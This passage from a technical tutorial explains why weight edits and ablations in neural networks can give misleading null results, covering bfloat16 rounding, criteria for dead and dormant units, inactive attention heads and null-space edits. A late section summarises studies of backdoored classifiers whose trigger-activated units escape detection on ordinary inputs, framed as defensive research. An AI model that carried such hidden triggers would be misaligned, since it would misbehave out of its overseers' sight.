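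The fourth step is needed because the metric may be much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Suppose a researcher edits three weights and knows the metric's gradient with respect to each.

| Weight | Intended change | Realised change | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0015 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.0039 | −2 |
| 0.09375 | 0.0015 | 0.00146 | 1 |

The realised edit is 27% larger than the intended one and points in a similar direction, with a cosine of 0.87, but its predicted effect on the metric has the opposite sign. Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding up the products gives a predicted effect of 0.0115 for the intended edit and −0.0063 for the realised one. Rounding erased the only change that would have raised the metric much.

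Rounding can also return many weights to their starting values while preserving nearly all of an update's effect, so counting changed weights can overstate what was lost. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) reran a stage of preference training on the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 with float32 master weights, then rounded the result to bfloat16. About 48% of the weights returned to their starting values. He then used the actual weight difference to calculate how much more the update moves the model's output probabilities than a random change of the same size. Rounding altered this figure by only 3%.

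If too little of the edit survives rounding, the simplest remedy is to run both the original and the edited model in float32 throughout. A float32 model and its rounded copy can behave very differently after training, so comparing an edited float32 model with a bfloat16 baseline would mix that difference with the effect of the edit. In one of the reinforcement-learning runs in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, the rounded copy solved 59.8% of a set of programming problems, while the float32 master solved 9.1%.

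Reloading the original weights after an experiment is also safer than reversing the edit. Multiplying a row by a factor such as 1.65 and rounding can make two weights with neighbouring values identical, and dividing by 1.65 afterwards can't recover both originals.

### Why a fixed tolerance misjudges equality

Programmers often treat two numbers as equal if they differ by less than some small fixed amount, such as $10^{-5}$. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that for bfloat16 weights this test can treat different values as equal and equal values as different, because the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values depends on their size.

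Just above 1,024, adjacent bfloat16 values are 8 apart. The float32 values 1024.001 and 1024.002 both round to 1,024 in bfloat16, but the tolerance test would count an edit from one to the other as a change because they differ by 0.001. Near $10^{-6}$, adjacent bfloat16 values are about $7 \times 10^{-9}$ apart. Doubling a weight from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ moves it through more than a hundred bfloat16 values, but the test would count this as no change. The second mistake is more likely in practice because trained weights are usually much closer to zero than to 1,024.

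The reliable test is exact equality after both sets of weights have gone through the same conversion. Zhu and colleagues use an equivalent test with a relative tolerance, which treats two stored weights as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3} \max(|w|, |\hat w|).$$

This works because any two different bfloat16 numbers of ordinary size differ by more than 0.1% of the larger one. The same tolerance would be wrong for float32 weights, because float32 can easily represent a 0.05% edit.

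## Finding dead, dormant and near-inactive units

An edit can have a path to the metric and survive rounding but still have no effect because the unit is off on the test inputs. Zeroing unit B in the three-unit network gave a null result for this reason. Researchers use several criteria to find such units, and these often disagree, so a claim that a unit is inactive means little without the criterion, threshold and inputs.

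A dead unit never activates on a stated set of inputs. A dormant unit has an average activation below a stated fraction of its layer's average. Every dead unit is therefore dormant, but a dormant unit may activate strongly on a few inputs.

### Units that never activate

Let $h_i(x)$ be the activation of unit $i$ at token $x$, given the text before it. The unit is dead on the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if

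$$\max_{1 \le n \le N} |h_i(x_n)| = 0.$$

For a ReLU unit, this means that the pre-activation was zero or negative every time.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) applied this criterion to OPT, an older family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, computer code and legal documents. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the MLP units never activated. The dead units were all in the first half of the network, and larger models tended to have more of them.

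Voita and colleagues note that these units may be unable to activate at all, or may respond only to patterns too rare to occur in the sample. The second explanation is plausible for at least some of them, because the largest model has 5,351 live units that each respond to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word such as "school", "School" and "schooling". A similar unit for a very rare word would look dead in most samples.

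### What silence on a sample implies

Suppose a unit activates on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a researcher samples $N$ tokens independently. The chance that the unit is silent on all of them is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the silence at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

A unit that is silent on a million independent tokens may still fire on up to about 3 tokens in a million. At that rate, it has a 14% chance of firing at least once in a test set of 50,000 tokens.

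Real samples usually support a weaker claim, because tokens from the same document are not independent. A unit that responds to the name of a chemical might fire fifty times in one article and never in the next thousand. Counting documents instead of tokens is more cautious. If the million tokens come from 1,000 documents and the unit never fires on any of them, this only shows that it fires in at most about 0.3% of documents.

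The bound also assumes that the researcher chose a single unit in advance. In a large layer, some units that fire at a rate of $3/N$ will be silent by chance. A bound that covers all $m$ units in a layer at once is about $\ln(20m)/N$, or roughly $12/N$ for 10,000 units.

None of this is necessary if the researcher measures activations on the test inputs themselves, which shows exactly which units are active in the experiment instead of estimating it from other text. A unit may be dead on a million tokens of Wikipedia but fire on the test prompts, or vice versa.

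The measurement should also use the same token positions as the edit. Voita and colleagues found units that activate only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text is about. For many units, most activations occurred on the special token that marks the start of the text. Including that token can make a unit look active even if it doesn't activate on any word of the prompt.

Which units are inactive varies a lot between inputs. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) asked the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B factual questions, each in ten languages. They called a unit non-activated on a fact if its activation at the last token was zero or negative in all ten languages. Fewer than 10% of non-activated units stayed that way across every fact in the test set, and fewer than 0.8% were inactive at every token of an input. A list of inactive units from one prompt is therefore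 a poor guide to the next prompt, and a list from the last token is a poor guide to edits that apply at every position, such as weight edits.

### Activation relative to the rest of the layer

Requiring a unit to be exactly zero misses units that are almost always off. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score that compares each unit with its layer. For a layer of $H$ units and a set of inputs $D$, the score of unit $i$ is

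$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,|h_k(x)|}.$$

The unit is $\tau$-dormant if $s_i \le \tau$. The scores in a layer average 1 under this formula, although the paper describes them as summing to 1. A threshold of $\tau = 0.1$ therefore means a tenth of the layer's average activation.

Sokar and colleagues used $\tau = 0$ to study how dormancy develops, and 0.025 or 0.1 when they reset dormant units during training. The share of dormant units rose steadily in networks learning to play Atari games but fell in a network learning to classify images with fixed labels. The share in game-playing agents is therefore weak evidence of the share in other models.

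A unit's score depends on the other units in its layer. Suppose 99 units in a layer have an average activation of 1 and one unit has an average of 10,000. The layer's average is then about 101, and each of the 99 units scores about 0.0099. All 99 count as dormant at $\tau = 0.025$, although none has become less active. The opposite error occurs when every unit in a layer is equally weak, because each then scores 1 and none counts as dormant.

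A unit can have a high score even if its activation is the same on every test input. If the activation is always 5, patching in the value from another test input replaces 5 with 5 and has no effect. The standard deviation of the activation across the test inputs is zero for such a unit. Zeroing the unit may still change the output, because later layers may rely on the constant.

Nor does a low score show that a unit has little influence, because the score ignores the outgoing weights. Wang and colleagues use a contribution score that includes them. If $v_i$ is the vector of unit $i$'s outgoing weights, its contribution at token $x$ is

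$$c_i(x) = \frac{|h_i(x)|\,\|v_i\|}{\sum_{k} |h_k(x)|\,\|v_k\|}.$$

A unit with an activation of 0.02 and an outgoing vector of length 100 adds a vector of length 2 to the residual stream, which is twice as long as the vector added by a unit with an activation of 1 and an outgoing vector of length 1.

In a ReLU network, a unit's dormancy score can change without any change in the function the network computes. Multiplying an average unit's incoming weights and bias by 0.01 shrinks its activation by a factor of 100 on every input, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 compensates exactly. In a large layer, the unit's dormancy score falls from 1 to about 0.01, so it counts as dormant at $\tau = 0.025$, but its contribution score stays the same.

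The contribution score still measures only the length of the vector a unit adds. The score is just as high when later layers don't use that vector, or when another unit's vector cancels it out.

### Scores based on gradients

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed GraMa, which has the same form as the dormancy score but uses gradients of the training loss $L$:

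$$G_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,\|\nabla_{h_i} L(x)\|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\,\|\nabla_{h_k} L(x)\|}.$$

A unit is inactive if $G_i \le \tau$. The recommended threshold is 0.01, against 0.02 for the activation score.

Liu and colleagues give three reasons why activations can mislead in modern networks. Where several branches merge, the activation after the merge doesn't show what each branch contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, a unit can output almost nothing and still be learning. And normalisation layers rescale a unit's output according to the other units' outputs.

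One experiment compared the two scores by removing the units that each identified from an agent learning to make a simulated dog walk. Removing the units with low gradients hurt the agent's performance less than removing those the other score identified. This supports using GraMa for its intended purpose of finding units that have stopped learning. The result is weaker evidence about a fixed network, because an agent in training can adapt to the loss of a unit.

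For a reach check, the metric can take the place of the training loss. The three-unit network then gives the following scores.

| Unit | Dormancy score | GraMa, gradient after the ReLU | GraMa, gradient before the ReLU | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.29 | 3 | 1 |

Unit A has the highest dormancy score, although no change to its activation can affect the metric. Unit B is off, but it has the highest GraMa score if the researcher takes the gradient after the ReLU.

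Liu and colleagues state a theorem that any unit with a dormancy score of zero in a ReLU network also has a GraMa score of zero. Their proof only covers the gradient taken before the ReLU, and unit B is a counterexample when the gradient is taken after it. Researchers who report GraMa scores should therefore specify whether they took the gradient before or after the ReLU.

The gradient of the loss can also vanish when the loss is already as low as it can go, even if the unit is strongly active. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by using the gradient of the network's outputs instead. For a unit with $k$ incoming weights $W_{i1}, \dots, W_{ik}$, they compute

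$$g_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left|\frac{\partial}{\partial W_{ij}} \sum_{n} f(x_n)\right|,$$

where $f(x_n)$ is the output on input $x_n$. They call a unit silent only if its dormancy score is at most 0.5 and its average $g_i$ is at most 0.05. The gradient threshold is an absolute number, so it suits the video-streaming agents in their experiments and may not suit a network with outputs on a different scale.

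The formula also adds up the outputs before taking the absolute value. If changing a weight raises the output on one input and lowers it equally on another, the two effects cancel. For a reach check, it is safer to take the absolute gradient of the metric on each test input and then average.

### Smooth and gated units

Most current language models don't use ReLU. Their units use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which approach zero for very negative inputs without quite reaching it. SiLU is

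$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

which gives about −0.27 at $z = -1$ and −0.03 at $z = -5$. A literal count of units that are always exactly zero would find almost no dead units in such a model, however little some of them contribute.

Many models also use gated units, which multiply two numbers:

$$h_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(a_i \cdot x)\,(b_i \cdot x).$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the unit's two sets of incoming weights. If $a_i \cdot x = -5$, the gate looks almost closed, but with $b_i \cdot x = 30$ the activation is still about −1. The sign of the activation doesn't show whether the gate is open either. With $a_i \cdot x = 3$ and $b_i \cdot x = -2$, the gate is wide open and the activation is −5.7.

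The units that Wang and colleagues counted as non-activated in BLOOMZ can still affect the output, because BLOOMZ uses GELU. A GELU unit's activation is zero or negative exactly when its pre-activation is, which is also when a ReLU unit is off. The ReLU unit then outputs exactly zero and passes no gradient. The GELU unit can output anything down to about −0.17 and usually still passes some gradient.

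Wang and colleagues also found that the shares of active and inactive units depended on the task in Llama 2 7B Chat, which has gated units. They classified units by sign, so these shares don't measure how many gated units contribute nothing.

In a model with smooth or gated units, a researcher can instead set a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and call a unit near-inactive on the test inputs if

$$\max_{x} |h_i(x)|\,\|v_i\| \le \varepsilon.$$

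This limits the length of the vector the unit adds to the residual stream at any test position. No value of $\varepsilon$ is right for every model, so it helps to report how the number of near-inactive units changes with $\varepsilon$.

### Latents in sparse autoencoders

Researchers often edit the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of a model's own units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

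$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $h$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction.

A useful latent may fire very rarely, which makes its average activation a poor criterion. Suppose a latent fires once in a million tokens, with a value of 10. Its average is 0.00001, so it would count as dormant beside latents that average 0.01, even if it is a perfect detector of a rare concept. A better criterion is the largest activation over a recent window of $W$ tokens:

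$$M_i(t) = \max_{t-W < s \le t} h_i(x_s).$$

The latent is dead at token $t$ if $M_i(t)$ is zero or below a small cutoff. A single firing anywhere in the window makes it count as alive, even if that firing was on an unusual token such as the start-of-text marker. During training, a latent that has stopped firing also counts as alive until its last firing leaves the window. As before, a window with no firings is consistent with a firing rate of up to about $3/W$ if the tokens are independent.

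*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) compares two designs. TopK keeps only the largest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. The paper's own design adjusts the sparsity penalty separately for each latent.

| Model and dictionary size | Target number of active latents per token | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, their design |
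|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-70M, 4,096 latents | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 latents | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

None of these autoencoders used the usual techniques for reviving dead latents during training, so the dead-latent figures for Llama are probably higher than in autoencoders that did. Fewer dead latents did not mean a more accurate reconstruction. With about 128 active latents on Llama, TopK explained 66% of the variance in the activations, while the other design explained 47%.

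Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that some latents were inactive because the training text, about 400 million tokens for Llama, was too short to activate very specialised ones. A latent that activates on other text can still be inactive on every test prompt, so a researcher should check its activation on those prompts before ablating it.

### Attention heads

An attention head can be inactive in more ways than an MLP unit can. At position $i$, the head averages the value vectors $v_j$ of the tokens it can see, using attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1:

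$$o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared six scores for detecting inactive heads. They also tried each score divided by its average in the layer, for twelve in all. For a text of $N$ tokens numbered from 0, the six scores are as follows.

| Score | Formula | Suggests inactivity when |
|---|---|---|
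| Attention to the first token | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_{i0}$ | High |
| Entropy of the attention weights | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathrm{Ent}(A_{i,:})$ | Low |
| Size of the first value vector | $\lVert v_0 \rVert$ | Low |
| Average size of the value vectors | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert$ | Low |
| Size of the output at the last token | $\lVert o_{N-1} \rVert$ | Low |
| Average size of the output | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert o_i \rVert$ | Low |

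The attention scores rest on the assumption that an inactive head attends to a sink with a near-zero value vector. If the value vector isn't small, the head still adds something to the residual stream. When all the attention goes to a start-of-text marker that is the same on every prompt, the head adds the same vector each time. It then resembles the constantly active unit, and patching in its output from another prompt has no effect.

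Only the output scores measure what the head passes on. If all the value vectors are small, the output must be small too, because an average of vectors can't be longer than the longest of them. But large value vectors that point in opposite directions can also produce a small output. And if only the first token's value vector is small, the output can still be large when the head attends to other tokens.

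To test the scores, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. During each forward pass, they computed a score for every head and zeroed the outputs of those beyond a threshold. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's. They measured accuracy on MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), PIQA (physical common sense) and WinoGrande (identifying what pronouns refer to).

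| Benchmark | Heads zeroed using attention to the first token | Heads zeroed using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.61% | 12.18% |
| PIQA | 10.01% | 21.38% |
| WinoGrande | 6.90% | 14.45% |

These are averages over the 14 models. On MMLU, the right-hand figure ranged from 5.76% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 20.60% for one version of OLMo 2.

The comparison favours the right-hand column because that column takes the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen by their results on the benchmark itself. However, one score, the average output size relative to the layer, ranked among the top three for 13 of the 14 models on MMLU. The advantage of looking at outputs is therefore unlikely to come only from having more scores to choose from.

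The procedure selected heads afresh for each input, so the result doesn't mean that 12% of heads are permanently useless. Some of the selected heads also had outputs well above zero. For OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, selecting 15% of heads on MMLU required a threshold of 0.457, so some of these heads had outputs almost half as large as their layer's average. The study zeroed 19.54% of this model's heads, which requires an even higher threshold, and accuracy stayed within 1%. Zeroing heads with outputs that large probably changed the logits, even though few answers changed. If ablating such a head leaves accuracy unchanged, inactivity doesn't adequately explain the null result.

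The same study provides some evidence on whether ignoring outgoing weights matters. A head's output passes through its own block of a final matrix before entering the residual stream, and that block could magnify a small output. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on three models, measuring the output after this step. On average they could zero 8.29% of heads, compared with 8.60% in the original test. The outgoing weights made little difference to the overall count in these models, although they could still matter for an individual head.

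The choice of inputs mattered much more for the attention score than for the relative output size. To select 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the threshold for attention to the first token had to be 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande and 0.265 on PIQA. The MMLU threshold can select heads that barely concentrate on the first token, since they need to give it only about 8% of their attention. The selected heads were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. For the relative output size, the thresholds stayed between 0.435 and 0.473, and the share of selected heads in each layer was similar across the three benchmarks.

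The share of inactive heads can stay the same while the particular heads that are inactive change. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fed the same model increasingly long pieces of three texts, the share of heads with small outputs fluctuated on short pieces and settled on longer ones. They also cite earlier work on Llama 2 7B in which the effect of zeroing a head depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. A researcher who ablates a head should therefore measure its output on the full test prompts, including any worked examples that precede the question.

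## What editing an inactive unit can and cannot do

If a ReLU unit is off on every test input, a researcher can work out the effect of many edits without running the model. A unit with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$ adds

$$v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

to its layer's output on input $x$. While the unit is off, the ReLU term is zero, so an edit has no effect unless it makes that term positive or overwrites it.

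### Edits to unit B

Unit B of the three-unit network has a pre-activation of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the unedited metric is 3. Zeroing the unit's activation leaves the metric at 3, and so does changing its outgoing weight, even from 2 to 2,000.

Edits to the bias have a threshold. Raising it by 0.5 brings the pre-activation to −0.5, and the unit stays off. Raising it by 2 brings the pre-activation to 1, which switches the unit on and moves the metric from 3 to 5. An increase of $d$ changes the metric by

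$$2\max(0,\; d - 1).$$

Lowering an inactive unit's bias by any amount has no effect on its output, and neither does multiplying its incoming weights and bias by the same positive number, because the pre-activation stays negative. A researcher who tries only these edits will get a null result at every strength, even though raising the bias far enough would activate the unit.

An edit $\delta$ to the incoming weights $w$ changes the pre-activation $w \cdot x + b$ by $\delta \cdot x$, so its effect depends on the input $x$. The smallest edit that brings the pre-activation up to zero points along $x$ and has length $|w \cdot x + b| / \|x\|$. If $x$ has length 50 and the pre-activation is −1, that length is only 0.02. An edit at right angles to $x$ never switches the unit on for that input. As an edit grows, it may switch the unit on for some test inputs before others. If the pre-activations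 on four inputs are −1, −3, −4 and −8, raising the bias by 2 switches the unit on for the first input only.

Setting B's activation to 1 bypasses the threshold and raises the metric by 2. Mean ablation can accidentally do the same. If B is off on the test inputs but averages 0.3 on the reference inputs, "removing" it sets its activation to 0.3 and raises the metric by 0.6. This increase comes from switching B on, so it doesn't measure B's contribution to the original output.

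Edits can also interact. Raising B's outgoing weight from 2 to 3 does not change the metric by itself, and raising the bias by 2 adds 2 to the metric, but making both edits adds 3. An outgoing-weight edit that had no effect can therefore begin to affect the metric after a later edit activates the unit.

### The same edits to a smooth or gated unit

A SiLU unit with a pre-activation of −1 has an activation of about −0.27, so most of these edits have some effect. The table shows the change in the metric for four units, each with an outgoing weight of 2.

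| Edit | ReLU, off (pre-activation −1) | ReLU, on (pre-activation 1) | SiLU (pre-activation −1) | SiLU (pre-activation −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set activation to 0 | 0 | −2 | +0.54 | +0.07 |
| Raise outgoing weight from 2 to 3 | 0 | +1 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Raise bias by 0.5 | 0 | +1 | +0.16 | −0.03 |
| Raise bias by 2 | +2 | +4 | +2.00 | −0.22 |
| Set activation to 1 | +2 | 0 | +2.54 | +2.07 |

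Raising the bias of the last unit lowers the metric, because SiLU decreases as its input rises toward about −1.3, where it reaches its minimum of about −0.28. At that minimum, the gradient with respect to the bias is zero even though the unit is contributing to the output. The table also has a zero for a unit that is on, because setting its activation to 1 does nothing when it is already 1.

The effects can be larger in a gated unit, because the second factor scales the activation. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe units that strengthen a direction in the residual stream when the gate is open but weaken it when the gate's pre-activation is slightly negative. Zeroing such a unit in the second case would remove this small weakening effect.

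In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) measured how much these negative values matter in three language models with gated units. They replaced each negative gate pre-activation $z$ with zero in a small share of units, chosen because the distribution of their pre-activations was furthest from a bell curve. This edit would have no effect in a ReLU network, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\max(z, 0)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, editing 2% of the units in each layer doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Doubling it in Qwen3 8B required editing 5%.

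Most units mattered far less. To match the damage from editing 1% of units, Kong and colleagues had to edit about 35% of the least unusual units in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. So treating a negative pre-activation as "off" is a fair approximation for many units, but a bad one for a few.

### An edit that depends on one unit's activation

The one-column edit that Hu and colleagues studied in Qwen3.5-0.8B shows how an outgoing-weight edit depends on a unit's activation. Let $W$ be the matrix of outgoing weights in the edited layer and $a$ the list of activations it multiplies. The edit subtracts $\alpha u$ from column 507 of $W$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The layer's new output is

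$$W'a = Wa - \alpha\, a_{507}\, u.$$

GPT-6 Astra built $u$ to separate words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe", from words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". The edit pushes the output away from doubt when unit 507's activation is positive and toward it when the activation is negative. If the activation is zero, the edit has no effect at any strength.

Astra compared the edit with several controls on 48 mathematics questions, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens.

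| Edit | Correct answers out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Subtract $u$ ($\alpha = 1$) | 20 |
| Add half of $u$ ($\alpha = -0.5$) | 0 |
| Subtract a random vector of the same length, at right angles to $u$ | 10 |
| Ablate unit 507 | 4 |

Ablating unit 507 lost only two correct answers, which could easily be chance. The column edit gained 14, and because it can act only through $a_{507}$, the unit must have been active on at least some tokens. The near-null ablation result therefore doesn't show that the unit is inactive or cannot affect the metric. The results can differ because ablation removes what the unit currently writes, whereas the column edit uses the unit's activation to write something new.

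Astra also varied the strength on 48 questions with a longer limit. The unedited model answered 7 correctly, and strengths of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5 and 2 gave 22, 25, 28, 21 and 18 correct answers. If unit 507 had been off throughout, every strength would have given 7.

A researcher can check whether a unit is inactive by recording its activation at every token of the unedited run, including those the model generates. The edited run can't diverge from the unedited one until the unit has a nonzero activation. If the activation is exactly zero throughout the unedited run, and both runs use the same random seed for sampling, the two outputs are identical. Recording activations on the prompt alone isn't enough, because the unit may first activate partway through the answer.

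### Resetting dormant units

In reinforcement learning, researchers sometimes edit dormant units in a way meant to leave the current output unchanged. Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, periodically finds τ-dormant units during training. It gives each unit new incoming weights, drawn from the distribution used at the start of training, and sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero. The new incoming weights may switch the unit on, but the zero outgoing weights stop it from affecting the output until training changes them.

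Resetting unit B might give it a pre-activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0. The metric is still 3, but B is now in the same position as unit A, and raising its outgoing weight from 0 to 2 would bring the metric to 5. The gradient with respect to that weight was 0 before the reset and is now 1, so training can start using the unit again.

How well a reset preserves the output depends on what the unit was contributing beforehand. If $R$ is the set of reset units, the input to the next layer changes by

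$$-\sum_{i \in R} h_i(x)\, v_i.$$

With τ = 0, every $h_i(x)$ in this sum is zero on the inputs used to find the dormant units, so the output on those inputs doesn't change. Sokar and colleagues used only 64 inputs for their Atari agents and 256 for their simulated robots. A unit that is silent on 64 independent inputs could still fire on up to about 4.6% of others, and resetting it would change the output there. Sokar and colleagues found roughly the same share of dormant units with batches of 32 to 1,024 inputs, but they used τ = 0.1 for this comparison, so that result gives little reassurance about units that seem exactly silent.

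With a positive τ, the reset also removes some activity on the scoring inputs. Sokar and colleagues describe the change as slight for small τ, which is usually reasonable. For example, if 30% of a layer's units each have a score of 0.1, resetting them removes 3% of the layer's average activation. But a unit that fires on one input in a thousand, at 50 times the layer's average, scores only 0.05, and resetting it could change the output on that input a lot. In their Atari experiments, ReDo worked better with τ = 0.1 than with 0 or 0.025, even though τ = 0 preserves the output most exactly.

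Sokar and colleagues found that agents performed worse on five Atari games when reset units received random outgoing weights instead of zero weights. They attribute this to the random weights changing the network's output.

A reset that preserves the output can still disrupt training. *PRIME* (2026) tracked a network that controls drones for emergency communications, and found more units with low activations than units with low gradients in three of its four hidden layers. Resetting every unit with a low activation would therefore discard some that training was still adjusting. The paper used a loose threshold, counting a unit's activation as low if it was up to half its layer's average. A ReLU unit that outputs exactly zero on every training input passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so resetting it doesn't interrupt any adjustment of those weights.

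### What the null results say about the unit

If ablating an inactive unit doesn't change the metric, the unit contributes nothing to the metric on the test inputs. The recorded activations already showed this, so the ablation only checks that the code ran correctly. The same is true of changing the unit's outgoing weights. If changing its incoming weights or bias doesn't change the metric, either the edit didn't push the unit over its threshold or switching the unit on didn't affect the metric. Recording the activation after the edit shows which happened.

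None of these results shows what the unit would do on an input that activates it. Backdoored networks, which an attacker has trained to misbehave when the input contains a secret trigger, show how much a unit's effect can differ between inputs. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) studied three in *Fine-Pruning*: a face recogniser triggered by a particular pair of sunglasses, a speech recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. They removed units from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on ordinary inputs.

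The first units removed were inactive on both ordinary and triggered inputs, and removing them changed nothing. The next were active only on triggered inputs, and removing them disabled the backdoor without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Removal continued until ordinary accuracy had fallen by about 4%, by which point the attack's success rate had dropped from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Testing only ordinary inputs would have given null results for the units that controlled the backdoor.

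Units that are normally inactive on ordinary inputs can still affect the output on those inputs if something activates them. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) perturbed units in backdoored image classifiers and produced the backdoor behaviour without a trigger in the image. The paper attributes this to the perturbation activating units that are normally close to zero on clean images.

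The same contrast can occur between tokens in a single text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences drawn from 64 characters. Three of these were triggers, each followed by a copy of the character before it. After any other character, the next one was drawn with fixed probabilities. Zeroing the attention layer made predictions after the triggers worse than random guessing but didn't affect the other predictions. The triggers were the three most common characters, so the damage would be easy to see in an average over the whole text. If they had been rare, the average might barely have changed, and only scoring each kind of token separately would have shown what the head does.

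## Weight edits that change nothing on the test inputs

A weight edit can survive rounding and still leave the output of its own layer exactly as it was. If a layer multiplies a vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, adding an edit $D$ to the matrix changes the result by

$$(W + D)x - Wx = Dx.$$

The edit does not change the matrix's output for $x$ if $Dx = 0$, that is, if $x$ lies in the null space of $D$. If this holds for every vector the matrix receives during the test, the rest of the forward pass is identical and the edit cannot affect the measured output.

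Changing the outgoing weights of an inactive unit is a special case, because the edited column of the matrix only ever multiplies zero. Other cases are harder to spot, because every entry of $x$ can be nonzero while the terms of $Dx$ cancel. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit $D$ is larger than the matrix $W$ it modifies. Its Frobenius norm $\|D\|_F$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 5, while $\|W\|_F$ is about 3.9. But on $x = (1, 2)$, the rows of $D$ give $2 - 2 = 0$ and $4 - 4 = 0$.

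| Input $x$ | $Wx$ | $Dx$ | $\lVert Dx \rVert / \lVert Wx \rVert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (5, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 4) | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1.9) | (4.8, 4.9) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.033 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (1, 2) | 0.45 |

A researcher who tested only the top two inputs would find no effect from an edit that changes the output by 45% on the last input.

### Measuring the change at the edited matrix

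To check for this, the researcher records every vector that enters the matrix during the unedited run and makes these vectors the columns of a matrix $K$. A language model applies the same weights at every token position, so $K$ needs a column for each position of each prompt and for each generated token. The overall size of the change is

$$\frac{\|DK\|_F}{\|WK\|_F}.$$

If this is zero, the null result is uninformative.

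A single ratio for the whole test set can mislead, so it's worth also computing $\|Dx\| / \|Wx\|$ for each column and reporting the median, the maximum and the positions with the largest values. For example, if an edit changes the output by 100% at one position in a thousand and does nothing elsewhere, and all the output vectors have the same length, the overall ratio is only 0.032. Whether the edit matters depends on whether that position determines the answer. Conversely, a large overall ratio may describe only the start-of-text token, which can dominate both norms if its input vector is much longer than the others.

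$D$ should be the edit actually present in the stored weights, because an edit that cancels exactly in float32 usually stops cancelling when its entries are rounded individually.

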